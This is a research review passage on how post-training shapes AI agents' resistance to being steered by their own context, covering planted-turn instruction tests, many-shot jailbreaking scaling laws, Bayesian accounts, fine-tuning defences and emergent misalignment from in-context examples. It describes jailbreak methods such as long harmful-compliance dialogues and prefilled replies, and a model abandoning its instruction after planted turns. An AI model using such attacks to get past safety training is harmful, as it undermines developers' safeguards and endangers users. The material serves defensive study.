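# Which features of post-training make AI agents resist steering by their own context

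## What does it mean for an agent to be steered by its own context?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Before each step the model reads its context, which includes its standing instructions, the user's messages, tool results and its own earlier turns. Agents tend to continue the patterns they find there. If an agent has made the same mistake several times, the record of those mistakes makes it more likely to repeat them, even when its instructions forbid it. In-context steering is a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone, without any change to the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it).

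Models differ widely in how much their own context steers them. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to give one fixed answer to every question, then showed them earlier assistant turns that gave a different answer. The instruction-following rate, the share of trials in which a model followed the instruction rather than the pattern, ranged from 1% to 99%. Scores on general capability tests did not predict which models would follow the instruction. Something else in how developers built the models must explain the range, and training is the obvious candidate.

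### Why models continue patterns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers first train it to make this prediction on a huge collection of text, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains that the model writes by adding a token to the text and predicting again from the longer text. From the second token onward, the model's input therefore includes its own output.

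Predicting well means working out what sort of text this is. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, make the point mathematically. They split the training error into one term for each position in the text. The lowest average error a model can reach at position $\ell$ is the uncertainty that remains about the token there once everything before it is known:

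$$h_\ell = H(X_\ell \mid X_1, \dots, X_{\ell-1})$$

For text whose statistics do not depend on position, this quantity never rises as the text goes on ($h_{\ell+1} \le h_\ell$). A model that comes close to the minimum everywhere must therefore use the earlier tokens wherever they carry information. In one of their toy cases, the training data covers two unrelated subjects, Harry Potter and Willy Wonka. A model that ignored the preceding words would have to keep hedging between the two instead of using those words to settle on one.

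This is in-context learning, which means doing a task from instructions or examples in the input, with no change to the weights. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) suggests that the ability comes partly from *parallel structure* in ordinary prose, where one passage repeats the form of another. Türkoğlu recounts that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without examples and 71.2% with some examples in the prompt.

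The mathematical argument by Riechers and colleagues applies to text like the model's training data. Transcripts in which someone repeatedly asks for one thing and gets another are presumably rare in that data, so the argument does not establish what a model will do with them. It does explain why earlier replies influence the next one at all. Nothing in the prediction objective gives an instruction more authority than the replies that follow it. If a person has asked for Russian and received French fifty times, French is a very good guess for the next reply.

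### How an agent's transcript is built

A model receives a chat as a single text, even though the chat looks like an exchange between two parties. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models shows the same conversation in two formats. The older interface took one string, with labels marking the human's words and the assistant's, while the newer one takes a list of messages, each with a role.

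*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, builds its prompt. Every item in the initial prompt has one of four roles, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The system prompt holds the standing instructions and comes before the conversation. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program around the model runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the user sees a reply.

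For reasons of cost, Codex normally keeps the old prompt intact at the head of the new one. Whatever the agent did at its third step it reads again at the fourth and at the fortieth, until the text grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. So although the assistant role has the lowest priority on paper, assistant turns can come to fill much of the page. (Whether training in such an order of priority, known as an instruction hierarchy, protects an agent from its own turns is a separate matter.)

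In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights each earlier token. As the history grew, the share of attention on the model's own previous replies rose steadily, while the share on user input stayed about level. Each token in a new reply also drew heavily on tokens at roughly the same position in earlier replies. Attention weights do not prove that copying caused the agents' errors, and Wan and colleagues describe only an association. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if an agent treated its own past replies as worked examples.

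### What training adds to the base model

A base model continues documents and makes an unreliable assistant. Post-training is all later training, meant to make the model useful and safe. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model towards the preferred one while limiting how far it moves from a fixed reference copy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or code. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each question and scores each against the rest of the group.

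The Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo 3 models by applying these stages in that order. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and the intermediate models along with the finished ones.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. A model's weights keep the effects of the training that taught it to reason even when this mode is off. An agent's reasoning also becomes part of its context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers send the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each exchange, along with the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages.

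### One instruction under three kinds of pressure

Camassa and Shiller tested whether a model keeps following an instruction when its context shows it doing something else. The first user message asks the model to translate every question into Russian. Between one and fifty planted turns follow, in which the assistant translates into French. The model then gets a new question, and a language detector checks whether it answers in Russian or French. Each model faced 35 sets of questions at each of twelve history lengths. Nobody in these conversations asks for French or argues for it, so the pull toward French comes entirely from repetition. This pull, called many-shot pressure, grows with the number of turns.

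In a version of the example without the fifty turns, the user asks for Russian and puts a single question, but someone has already written the opening words of the assistant's reply in French, and the model has to continue from this "prefill". Here the pressure comes from the half-finished sentence, since changing language in the middle of it makes strange text. Prefilling began as a convenience for developers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for fixing an output format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic's newest models no longer allow it, and a request with a prefilled reply returns an error, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Outside researchers can therefore study this pressure only on models that still accept a prefill, which include any model whose weights they can download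 and run themselves.

The remaining case is an inherited history, where an agent takes over a half-finished job. Suppose the job is a series of weekly reports, and the system prompt asks for Russian, but the log shows that the agent's predecessor wrote every report in French. These are repeated examples too, but the French reports also exist outside the log, perhaps with readers who expect the next one to match, and a Russian report would break the series. The new agent has to decide whether the earlier choice was an error or part of the job. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind around simulated stock trading. A weaker model trades for 30 steps and strays from its assigned goal, then a different model takes over for ten more.

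Handovers like this happen in ordinary use. Anthropic notes that when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the text and tool calls carry over but the earlier reasoning does not. The successor therefore receives the French reports without any reason its predecessor may have worked out for using French.

A defence against one of these pressures may not work against the others. A model might learn to break off a French sentence and start again in Russian, but still begin its next reply in French after fifty complete French replies.

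### Why resistance is not simply good

In the Russian test, Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, was given a conversation with 43 French turns and had its reasoning mode on. In its written reasoning, it went back and forth over the conflict and concluded that the user "might have intended French, and the initial instruction was a mistake". It then answered in French. The test counts this as a failure, but a person who joined the conversation late and saw 43 French replies pass without complaint might well have concluded the same, because what people let pass is evidence about what they want. The experiment deliberately sets up a case in which that evidence is misleading.

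Being steered by context often does not mislead an agent. Türkoğlu describes a system that looked up its answers in a stored copy of Wikipedia. With the 2016 copy, it correctly named 70% of a sample of world leaders from 2016, but only 4% of those from 2018. Replacing the copy changed its answers without retraining. A model that always used what it memorized in training instead of its context would not have benefited from the new copy.

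Post-training seems to shift this balance. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on statements that contradict what the models remember. Most tuned versions agreed with these statements less often than their base models or about as often, but the tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, agreed 18.1% more. Agreeing less is an improvement only when the model's memory is correct, which the agreement rate does not measure.

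Agents face the same trade-off with their own histories. Old turns contain both what the agent has found out and the habits it has fallen into, so discarding them loses both. Wan and colleagues gave agents either the whole record or only the last six rounds. Qwen3-8B did worse with the whole record in all eight of their environments, averaging 54.4 points compared with 64.9 for the last six rounds. Results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, were mixed. The full history lowered its score from 82.0 to 62.0 in a maze, but raised it from 52.5 to 62.0 in a simulated household and from 37.8 to 45.5 in a web-shopping task.

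Menon and colleagues also raise the safety objection that an agent which holds firmly to its goal may lack corrigibility, the readiness to let people correct or redirect it. They add that because current agents can't pursue a goal steadily over a long context, a deceptive or manipulative one could do less harm. In the language example, if the user writes after twenty turns that French would be better from now on, a model trained to put the first instruction above everything that comes later would keep answering in Russian.

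### What would count as an answer

The question is which training makes a model ignore the wrong context while still using the right context. Measuring how often a model follows instructions despite planted French turns tests only whether it ignores the wrong context. A model that ignored everything after the first message would score perfectly and be useless as an agent. The evaluation also needs cases where the model should act on later context, such as when a user changes their mind or a tool result contradicts the model's memory.

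To attribute either result to a feature of training, we need to compare two models under the same pressure that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. This is rarely possible with commercial models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes how recent systems increasingly combine supervised examples, preference optimization, several forms of reinforcement learning and later transfer from teacher models, so two of them usually differ in many ways at once. Open pipelines allow a much closer comparison. Camassa and Shiller tested three versions of one Olmo model, saved after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, on the same conversations. They can therefore attribute a difference between consecutive versions to the training stage between them. However, each stage has its own data as well as its own method, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

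Reasoning is harder to isolate. Olmo 3 has a Think variant, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct variant, which does not, but the two also differ in training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter family, in which Instruct starts from an early Think version and then trains on about 2.2 million further examples, with the reasoning removed and function calling added. Any gap between the finished models could come from those examples. The study also suppresses reasoning in the Think model without changing its weights, by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. This separates the effect of the reasoning mode from that of training, but the empty block is a prefill, so an experiment on prefilled text would need another way to turn reasoning off. Outsiders cannot make the comparison on Claude Fable 5.2 because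 Anthropic keeps reasoning always enabled.

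## How does the pull of repeated examples grow, and what can training change?

Fifty planted French replies pull a model toward French more strongly than five do. An agent's history can run to hundreds of steps, so how the pull grows with more examples affects how hard it is to train away. If the pull levelled off after a few dozen turns, training would only have to outweigh a fixed amount of pressure, but if it keeps growing, a model that passes every test with ten examples may still follow the pattern when there are a thousand.

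The most detailed public measurements come from research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. This research has higher stakes than the Russian test but the same structure, with the model's safety training in place of the instruction.

### The 2024 measurements

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models long invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, followed by a new harmful request. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which newer models have long since replaced. They also used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and harmless questions that the invented assistant answered with insults. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on the dangerous requests, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality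 questions, around 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the behaviour.

Success counts hide most of this growth. If a model's chance of complying rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred trials will probably record zero both times. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigns to a particular undesired answer, and took its negative logarithm. This quantity, the loss, is zero when the model is certain to give the answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

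$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{undesired answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

$C$ sets the starting level, $a$ sets how fast the loss falls as examples accumulate, and $K$ is the floor that the loss approaches. When $K$ is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers call $C$ the intercept and $a$ the slope.

The same kind of curve also fit harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaks and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, it may be hard to remove one and keep the other. In their tests of different-sized models from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones tended to have steeper slopes and so needed fewer examples.

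### Why the slope matters more than the intercept

A hypothetical model with $K = 0$, $C = 4$ and $a = 0.5$ has a loss of $4/\sqrt{64} = 0.5$ after 64 examples, so the probability of the undesired answer is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. If further training doubles $C$ to 8, the model needs 256 examples to reach 61%. If training instead halves $a$ to 0.25 and leaves $C$ at 4, it needs 4,096.

In general, the model reaches a loss of $L$ at $n = (C/L)^{1/a}$. Doubling $C$ multiplies $n$ by $2^{1/a}$, which is four in this case, while halving $a$ squares $n$.

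| Number of examples | Original ($C=4$, $a=0.5$) | Higher intercept ($C=8$, $a=0.5$) | Flatter slope ($C=4$, $a=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 4,096 | 94% | 88% | 61% |

In a safety test with a single example, the model with the higher intercept would look much safer, at 0.03% against 1.8% for the model with the flatter slope. The two improved models are equal at 16 examples, and beyond that the one with the flatter slope is safer. Training that changes only the intercept delays the effect, and in a test with few examples that delay can easily look like immunity.

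Anil and colleagues grant that a delay might be enough for a product with a limited context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. But context windows have grown quickly, from around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models by April 2024, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

Raising $K$ would also help, because it would limit the probability no matter how many examples the context held. With $K = 2$, the limit would be $e^{-2}$, about 14%.

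These percentages make most sense for one-word answers. A long reply can be worded in many ways, so any exact wording has a tiny probability even when the model is certain to comply. For long replies, the trend in the loss is informative, but its level doesn't measure how often the model complies.

### What ordinary post-training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during SFT and reinforcement learning on general conversations. Both kinds of training raised the intercept without lowering the slope.

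Anthropic then trained models against the attack itself. For SFT, they wrote harmless replies to attack dialogues containing up to ten examples, trained a model on them, and tested it on dialogues with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they added similar dialogues to the training of a smaller Claude 2.0 model, where a preference model penalized harmful replies. In both cases the intercept rose again, but the slope stayed about the same and $K$ did not shift significantly, so Anthropic wrote that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

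One check helps rule out the simple explanation that the models had not learned the right replies well enough. It tested whether showing the SFT-trained model a history of good answers made another good answer more likely. After enough training, the history no longer had this effect, because the model already gave good answers without examples. Bad examples still pulled it away from good answers at roughly the same rate as before.

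Changing the prompt worked better than changing the weights. With 205 examples in the context, placing warning text around the prompt cut the attack success rate on one category of requests from 61% to 2%. So the model could evidently resist a long run of bad examples when the context included a warning. Anil and colleagues left open whether a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could work as well.

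### Post-training as a change of prior

Why would training move the intercept and leave the slope alone? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the various behaviours that the text might call for, and treats each example as evidence about which one it is. For one behaviour ($+$) against all the alternatives ($-$), the probability of a further matching example after $n$ of them is

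$$p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{\kappa n+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{\kappa n+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{\kappa n}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{\kappa n}\rho^-}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors, $P^+$ is the probability of such an example if the behaviour is in force, $P^-$ is the probability if it is not, and $\kappa$ is how much the model learns from each example.

The formula is easier to follow as odds. The odds in favour of the behaviour start at $\rho^+/\rho^-$, and every example multiplies them by the same factor, $(P^+/P^-)^{\kappa}$. If each example doubles the odds, a behaviour that starts at 1 to 1,000 reaches roughly even odds after ten examples. Training that makes the behaviour a thousand times less likely is a large improvement in everyday use, but the odds then start at 1 to 1,000,000 and become roughly even after twenty examples, only ten more than before.

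Training could instead change the model's knowledge of the behaviour, which this framework represents as $P^+$. As examples accumulate, the probability of the undesired answer, $p_n$, approaches $P^+$, so lowering $P^+$ lowers that limit. A higher $K$ in the power law has the same effect. $K$ did not change in the Claude experiments, as one would expect if post-training had changed the priors but not the knowledge.

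Arora and colleagues tested this on toy models, where they knew exactly what the training data contained. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial text drawn equally from five random generators. Then they fine-tuned each model on text from only one generator and looked at how easily examples in the context could get it to predict text from the other four again. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but changed the model's knowledge of the generators much less.

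Larger models also needed more SFT before their prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured generator. These toy models had at most 114 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but the finding is consistent with the steeper slopes of the larger Claude models. It suggests that a fixed amount of safety training may give less protection as models grow.

DPO changed the models more deeply than SFT did in these experiments. It altered their knowledge of all five generators and even lowered the probability they assigned to text from the favoured one. It also distorted the curves, so every formula Arora and colleagues tried fitted them less well. This makes the DPO result harder to interpret than the SFT result. DPO is also not obviously an improvement, because it damaged the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one.

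Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior on harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. They add that this may be because developers use far less computing power for instruction tuning than for pretraining. More instruction tuning might also change the model's knowledge of the behaviour.

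These results don't prove that language models reason by Bayes' theorem. On seven real models, the Bayesian formula fitted the curves about as well as the power law, and a logistic curve with no Bayesian motivation fitted slightly better. The Bayesian formula did best in one test on toy models, which involved predicting the whole curve from its first 5%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a way to shift the prior directly. They added a vector to a model's internal activations, which pushes it towards or away from a trait, and combined this with up to 128 examples of the trait in the context. In their account, later examples count for somewhat less than earlier ones, and the log-odds of the behaviour are

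$$\log o = a'm + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the added vector, $b$ is the starting log-odds, and $a'$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. On Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for vector strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then sudden. Pushing against the trait moved the curve to the right.

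The model tips when the log-odds of the behaviour reach zero, which without an added vector happens at $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ examples. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the initial log-odds against a behaviour would quadruple the number of examples needed. This is a larger increase than the simpler Bayesian formula gives, but the tipping point still exists. Because the change is sudden, a model can look steady for a long stretch of its history until shortly before it tips.

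Removing knowledge is rarely an option for agents. A developer might accept a model forgetting how to help with a weapon, but would not want it to forget French just because some conversations call for Russian. The remaining option is to change how much the model infers from its own earlier turns, so that fifty French replies count for less when an instruction contradicts them.

### A fine-tuning recipe that flattened the slope

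Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope. (Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study.) They fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Many of these were recovery examples, in which an assistant gives between 8 and 65 harmful or insulting answers, then refuses the last request or answers it politely. In the main experiment, the training signal came only from this final reply, so the model wasn't trained to produce the bad ones. Half of these dialogues marked the speakers with invented labels instead of the model's standard ones. The rest of the data was normal conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning.

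The cleanest before-and-after comparison uses test dialogues with invented speaker labels. A negative slope here means that the undesired answer's loss falls as examples accumulate, so the answer becomes more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted the logarithm of the loss per token, so their numbers are on a different scale from the worked example above.

| Test dialogues | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
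|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The slope rose on all four sets and the intercept barely moved, which is almost the reverse of the 2024 result. The model's replies also improved. At the longest histories with standard labels, two AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate on the insult set, and 54% to 79% on the other three. After fine-tuning, they rated 96% to 100% as appropriate on every set.

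After training, the model could still do ordinary in-context learning, at least on the task tested. It saw strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and had to work out the rule without instructions. It did essentially as well as before. Its score on a general conversation benchmark did not change significantly, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Its style got somewhat worse. In long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, though they found nothing inappropriate in the new ones.

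Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels for their success where earlier attempts failed, and report that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The variety may stop a model from learning to refuse only when it sees one particular layout. But I would give at least as much weight to the lengths of the dialogues. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured how well the training carried over to longer dialogues. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48, so their main test included no dialogues longer than the longest in training.

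The researchers acknowledge that their 8,192-token context window kept them from trying longer attacks. On the set where the slope stayed negative, they project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, about four times what fits in that window. The odd-and-even puzzle is also limited as evidence. It shows that the model can still learn a new rule from examples, but no instruction contradicts the rule and nobody changes their mind halfway through, so a model that had learned to stick too closely to its own earlier turns could still pass.

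### Many-shot pressure on newer models

Public many-shot tests are run on much older models than the ones people now use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), for instance, evaluates a defence with 32 examples on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released before 2026.

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B with up to 128 examples in the context. They also compared Olmo's training stages. Each model received 1,404 harmful requests, each presented twice with different examples. Gemma, Llama and Olmo generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose, while GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied throughout. So harmful examples in the context can still sway a model released in 2026.

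Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B specifically against many-shot attacks, but they have no direct evidence. Their results also don't show what kind of resistance the model has, because they measured how often models complied but didn't fit a power law to the data. A low compliance rate up to 128 examples could come from a flat slope or from a very high intercept.

Dai and Patel were mainly interested in mixed histories, where some of the earlier answers are harmful and others are ordinary help with ordinary questions. Real agents' records probably look more like this than like an unbroken run of bad behaviour. With the number of harmful examples held fixed, adding ordinary ones made Gemma and Llama refuse more often, had no significant effect on Olmo, and made GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more compliant. These results count against the idea that models simply learn from the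 context that the assistant always says yes, because ordinary help should then have raised compliance in every model. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma and Llama instead take the ordinary answers as signs of a helpful and harmless assistant. This fits the idea that models treat examples as evidence about which behaviour is in force.

The order of the examples is a bigger problem for the Bayesian formula, which gives an example the same weight wherever it appears. With 32 harmful and 32 ordinary examples, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in Olmo. An agent's most recent steps may therefore matter much more than a count of its mistakes would suggest.

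A model that refuses a request can still be partly steered by the examples in its context. When the example answers all opened with the same neutral word, Llama copied that opening in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never did. Both models' refusals would count as complete resistance in an attack success rate, even though the examples still affected Llama's wording.

### When narrow examples change conduct broadly

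Undesired behaviour sometimes spreads beyond the kind shown in the examples, unlike in the cases described so far. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, for example on insecure code, and later found that examples in the context could also cause it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, asked which feature of the context causes this. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as a series of questions and answers, with an open slot for the next answer, or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many of them about other subjects, and a second model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

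Finance examples led to misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often in question-and-answer form than as documents, and sports examples 31.6 points more often. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues kept only 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. On these, finance examples led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time in question-and-answer form and 1.1% of the time as documents.

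Misaligned answers required both bad content and a context that presented it as behaviour to continue. Labelling the same question-and-answer pairs as bad examples or as someone else's case eliminated the effect, so the layout alone was not the cause. An explicit request to continue in the same manner raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68.0% for documents, and from 3.9% to 52.3% for a log of assistant answers. The same request attached to sensible advice produced no misaligned answers.

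Fine-tuning shows a similar sensitivity. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the substance, and the resulting misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the study supports the result on context only by analogy.

The experiment most relevant to agents put the bad advice in genuine earlier turns, either as the assistant's own replies or as tool output. Without a request to continue, at most 4.8% of answers were misaligned. With one, Gemini's rate rose by roughly 45 points for both kinds of history. The rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the advice was in assistant turns, but stayed below 2% when it came from a tool. It is unclear which condition, with or without the request, is closer to ordinary agent use. Agents are constantly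 told to carry on with a task, but Liu and colleagues' request also asked the model to keep the attitude and decision rule of the earlier answers.

The effect also did not grow as the power law would predict. In Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect in groups of two to eight, and longer runs weakened it because the model began to refuse. A curve fitted to one undesired behaviour may not predict how far that behaviour spreads.

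GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between examples and documents. Several smaller open models showed no consistent gap even at 128 examples, though many of their answers were refusals or incoherent. Because the resistant models come from different companies, this comparison can't show what protects them.

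## Which stages of post-training weaken the pull of examples?

Post-training seems to make models only partly resistant to patterns in their context. Released models respond less than their base models do to examples of one person's opinions or style. But in Camassa and Shiller's tests, three or fewer contrary turns were enough to make nine of the 13 models fail at least half the time to repeat a fixed phrase as instructed.

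### Eliciting a skill and overriding a prior

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. In capability elicitation, examples show the model which task to do. For instance, three film reviews marked as positive or negative show it that the task is to classify reviews, but the model can already recognize a positive review. In in-context steerability, the model must also adjust its predictions to fit the examples. Given twenty survey answers from one person, it must move from its general expectation of how people answer towards what that person's answers suggest.

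Sorensen and colleagues gathered more than 90 survey-style tasks, including predicting individual people's opinions, their preferences between chatbot replies, and random draws from a distribution of numbers. For each task, a model read a description and then a series of examples, and they measured the probability it gave each new answer before seeing it. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying three prompt formats on each tuned model and keeping the best result.

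Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting chatbot preferences, which is close to what instruction-tuned models train on. On eight ordinary capability datasets, however, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. Instruction tuning therefore harmed in-context learning mainly in tasks where the examples had to move the model away from what it would otherwise predict.

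The drops in accuracy were often small, though. On a task built from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Loss rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong, so a model that gives nearly the same answers with more confidence will score much worse. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also less well calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to how often they were right. Much of the lost steerability therefore looks like overconfidence. The scores also average over different numbers of examples, so we can't tell from them whether tuning reduced the effect of each example or only made the model favor some answers more strongly before it saw any examples.

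Sorensen and colleagues suggest possible causes, including very strong priors and too much training on tasks with a single right answer, but did not test them. They did show that further training can largely reverse the weakening. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT on long runs of examples from one source, in random order, where the model has to predict each answer from the ones before it. They scaled loss so that a pretrained model trained this way scores 1.00. On multiple-choice tasks, instruction-tuned models averaged 2.62 before Spectrum Tuning and 1.08 after it.

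All these results compare a company's base model with its finished one, so they show the combined effect of post-training but not which stage caused it.

### What happens as training pushes harder

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran the training themselves and tracked how steerability changed during it. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that express opposite sides of a cultural value. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested each copy on questions it had not seen.

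They took three measurements. The default is the share of questions on which the model picks the trained side when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular view. Default collapse means this share approaches 100%. Steerability is the share on which the model picks whichever side the prompt asks for, tested in both directions, so a model that always gives the trained answer scores zero. Recognition is the share on which the model can tell which side each option expresses.

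Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions before training, 27% after 48 small SFT updates, and 0.9% by the end. Recognition fell from 76% to 11%, while the default reached 100%. Steerability fell just as much on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

DPO and RLHF had similar effects. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards answers according to a second model trained on people's preferences, and here that model learned from pairs labelled by the side they expressed. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini stayed steerable on more than 80% of questions at the weakest setting but on fewer than 25% at the strongest. With RLHF, Llama's default barely moved at the weakest setting and reached 92% at the strongest, and multiple-choice steerability fell faster as the pressure rose.

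The theory behind both methods helps explain why pressure matters. Both aim at a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker tie to the starting model. If one answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Suppose the reward takes no account of any examples in the prompt. The factor is then the same after fifty examples as after one, which makes it a change of prior in the sense of the Bayesian account by Arora and colleagues. With $\beta\Delta = 7$ the factor is about 1,100, which about ten more contrary examples would cancel if each doubled the odds. A real network may behave differently on prompts unlike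 those it trained on, but the formula gives some reason to expect that preference training delays the pull of examples without flattening it.

Dierking and colleagues steered their models with written instructions, not examples, so their results bear on whether a model with a strong trained preference can still follow instructions. A model trained hard enough to answer in Russian would resist fifty French replies in its context, but it might also answer in Russian when the user asks for French.

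The experiment cannot rank the methods because each run started from the same kind of untrained copy instead of following another stage, the pressure of SFT and DPO can't be compared on a common scale, and each setting was run only once. The size of the loss of steerability also depends heavily on the form of the answer. At a checkpoint where the Llama models' multiple-choice steerability was 0.7%, their free-form answers still leaned towards the side they hadn't been trained on when that side was requested. These answers scored 4.89 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

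A model can have a strong default without losing this much steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed Llama models only to say which option expressed which side. Steerability returned to 95%, while the default stayed at 90%. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt, but the models had evidently not lost the ability permanently.

### An instruction against up to fifty planted turns

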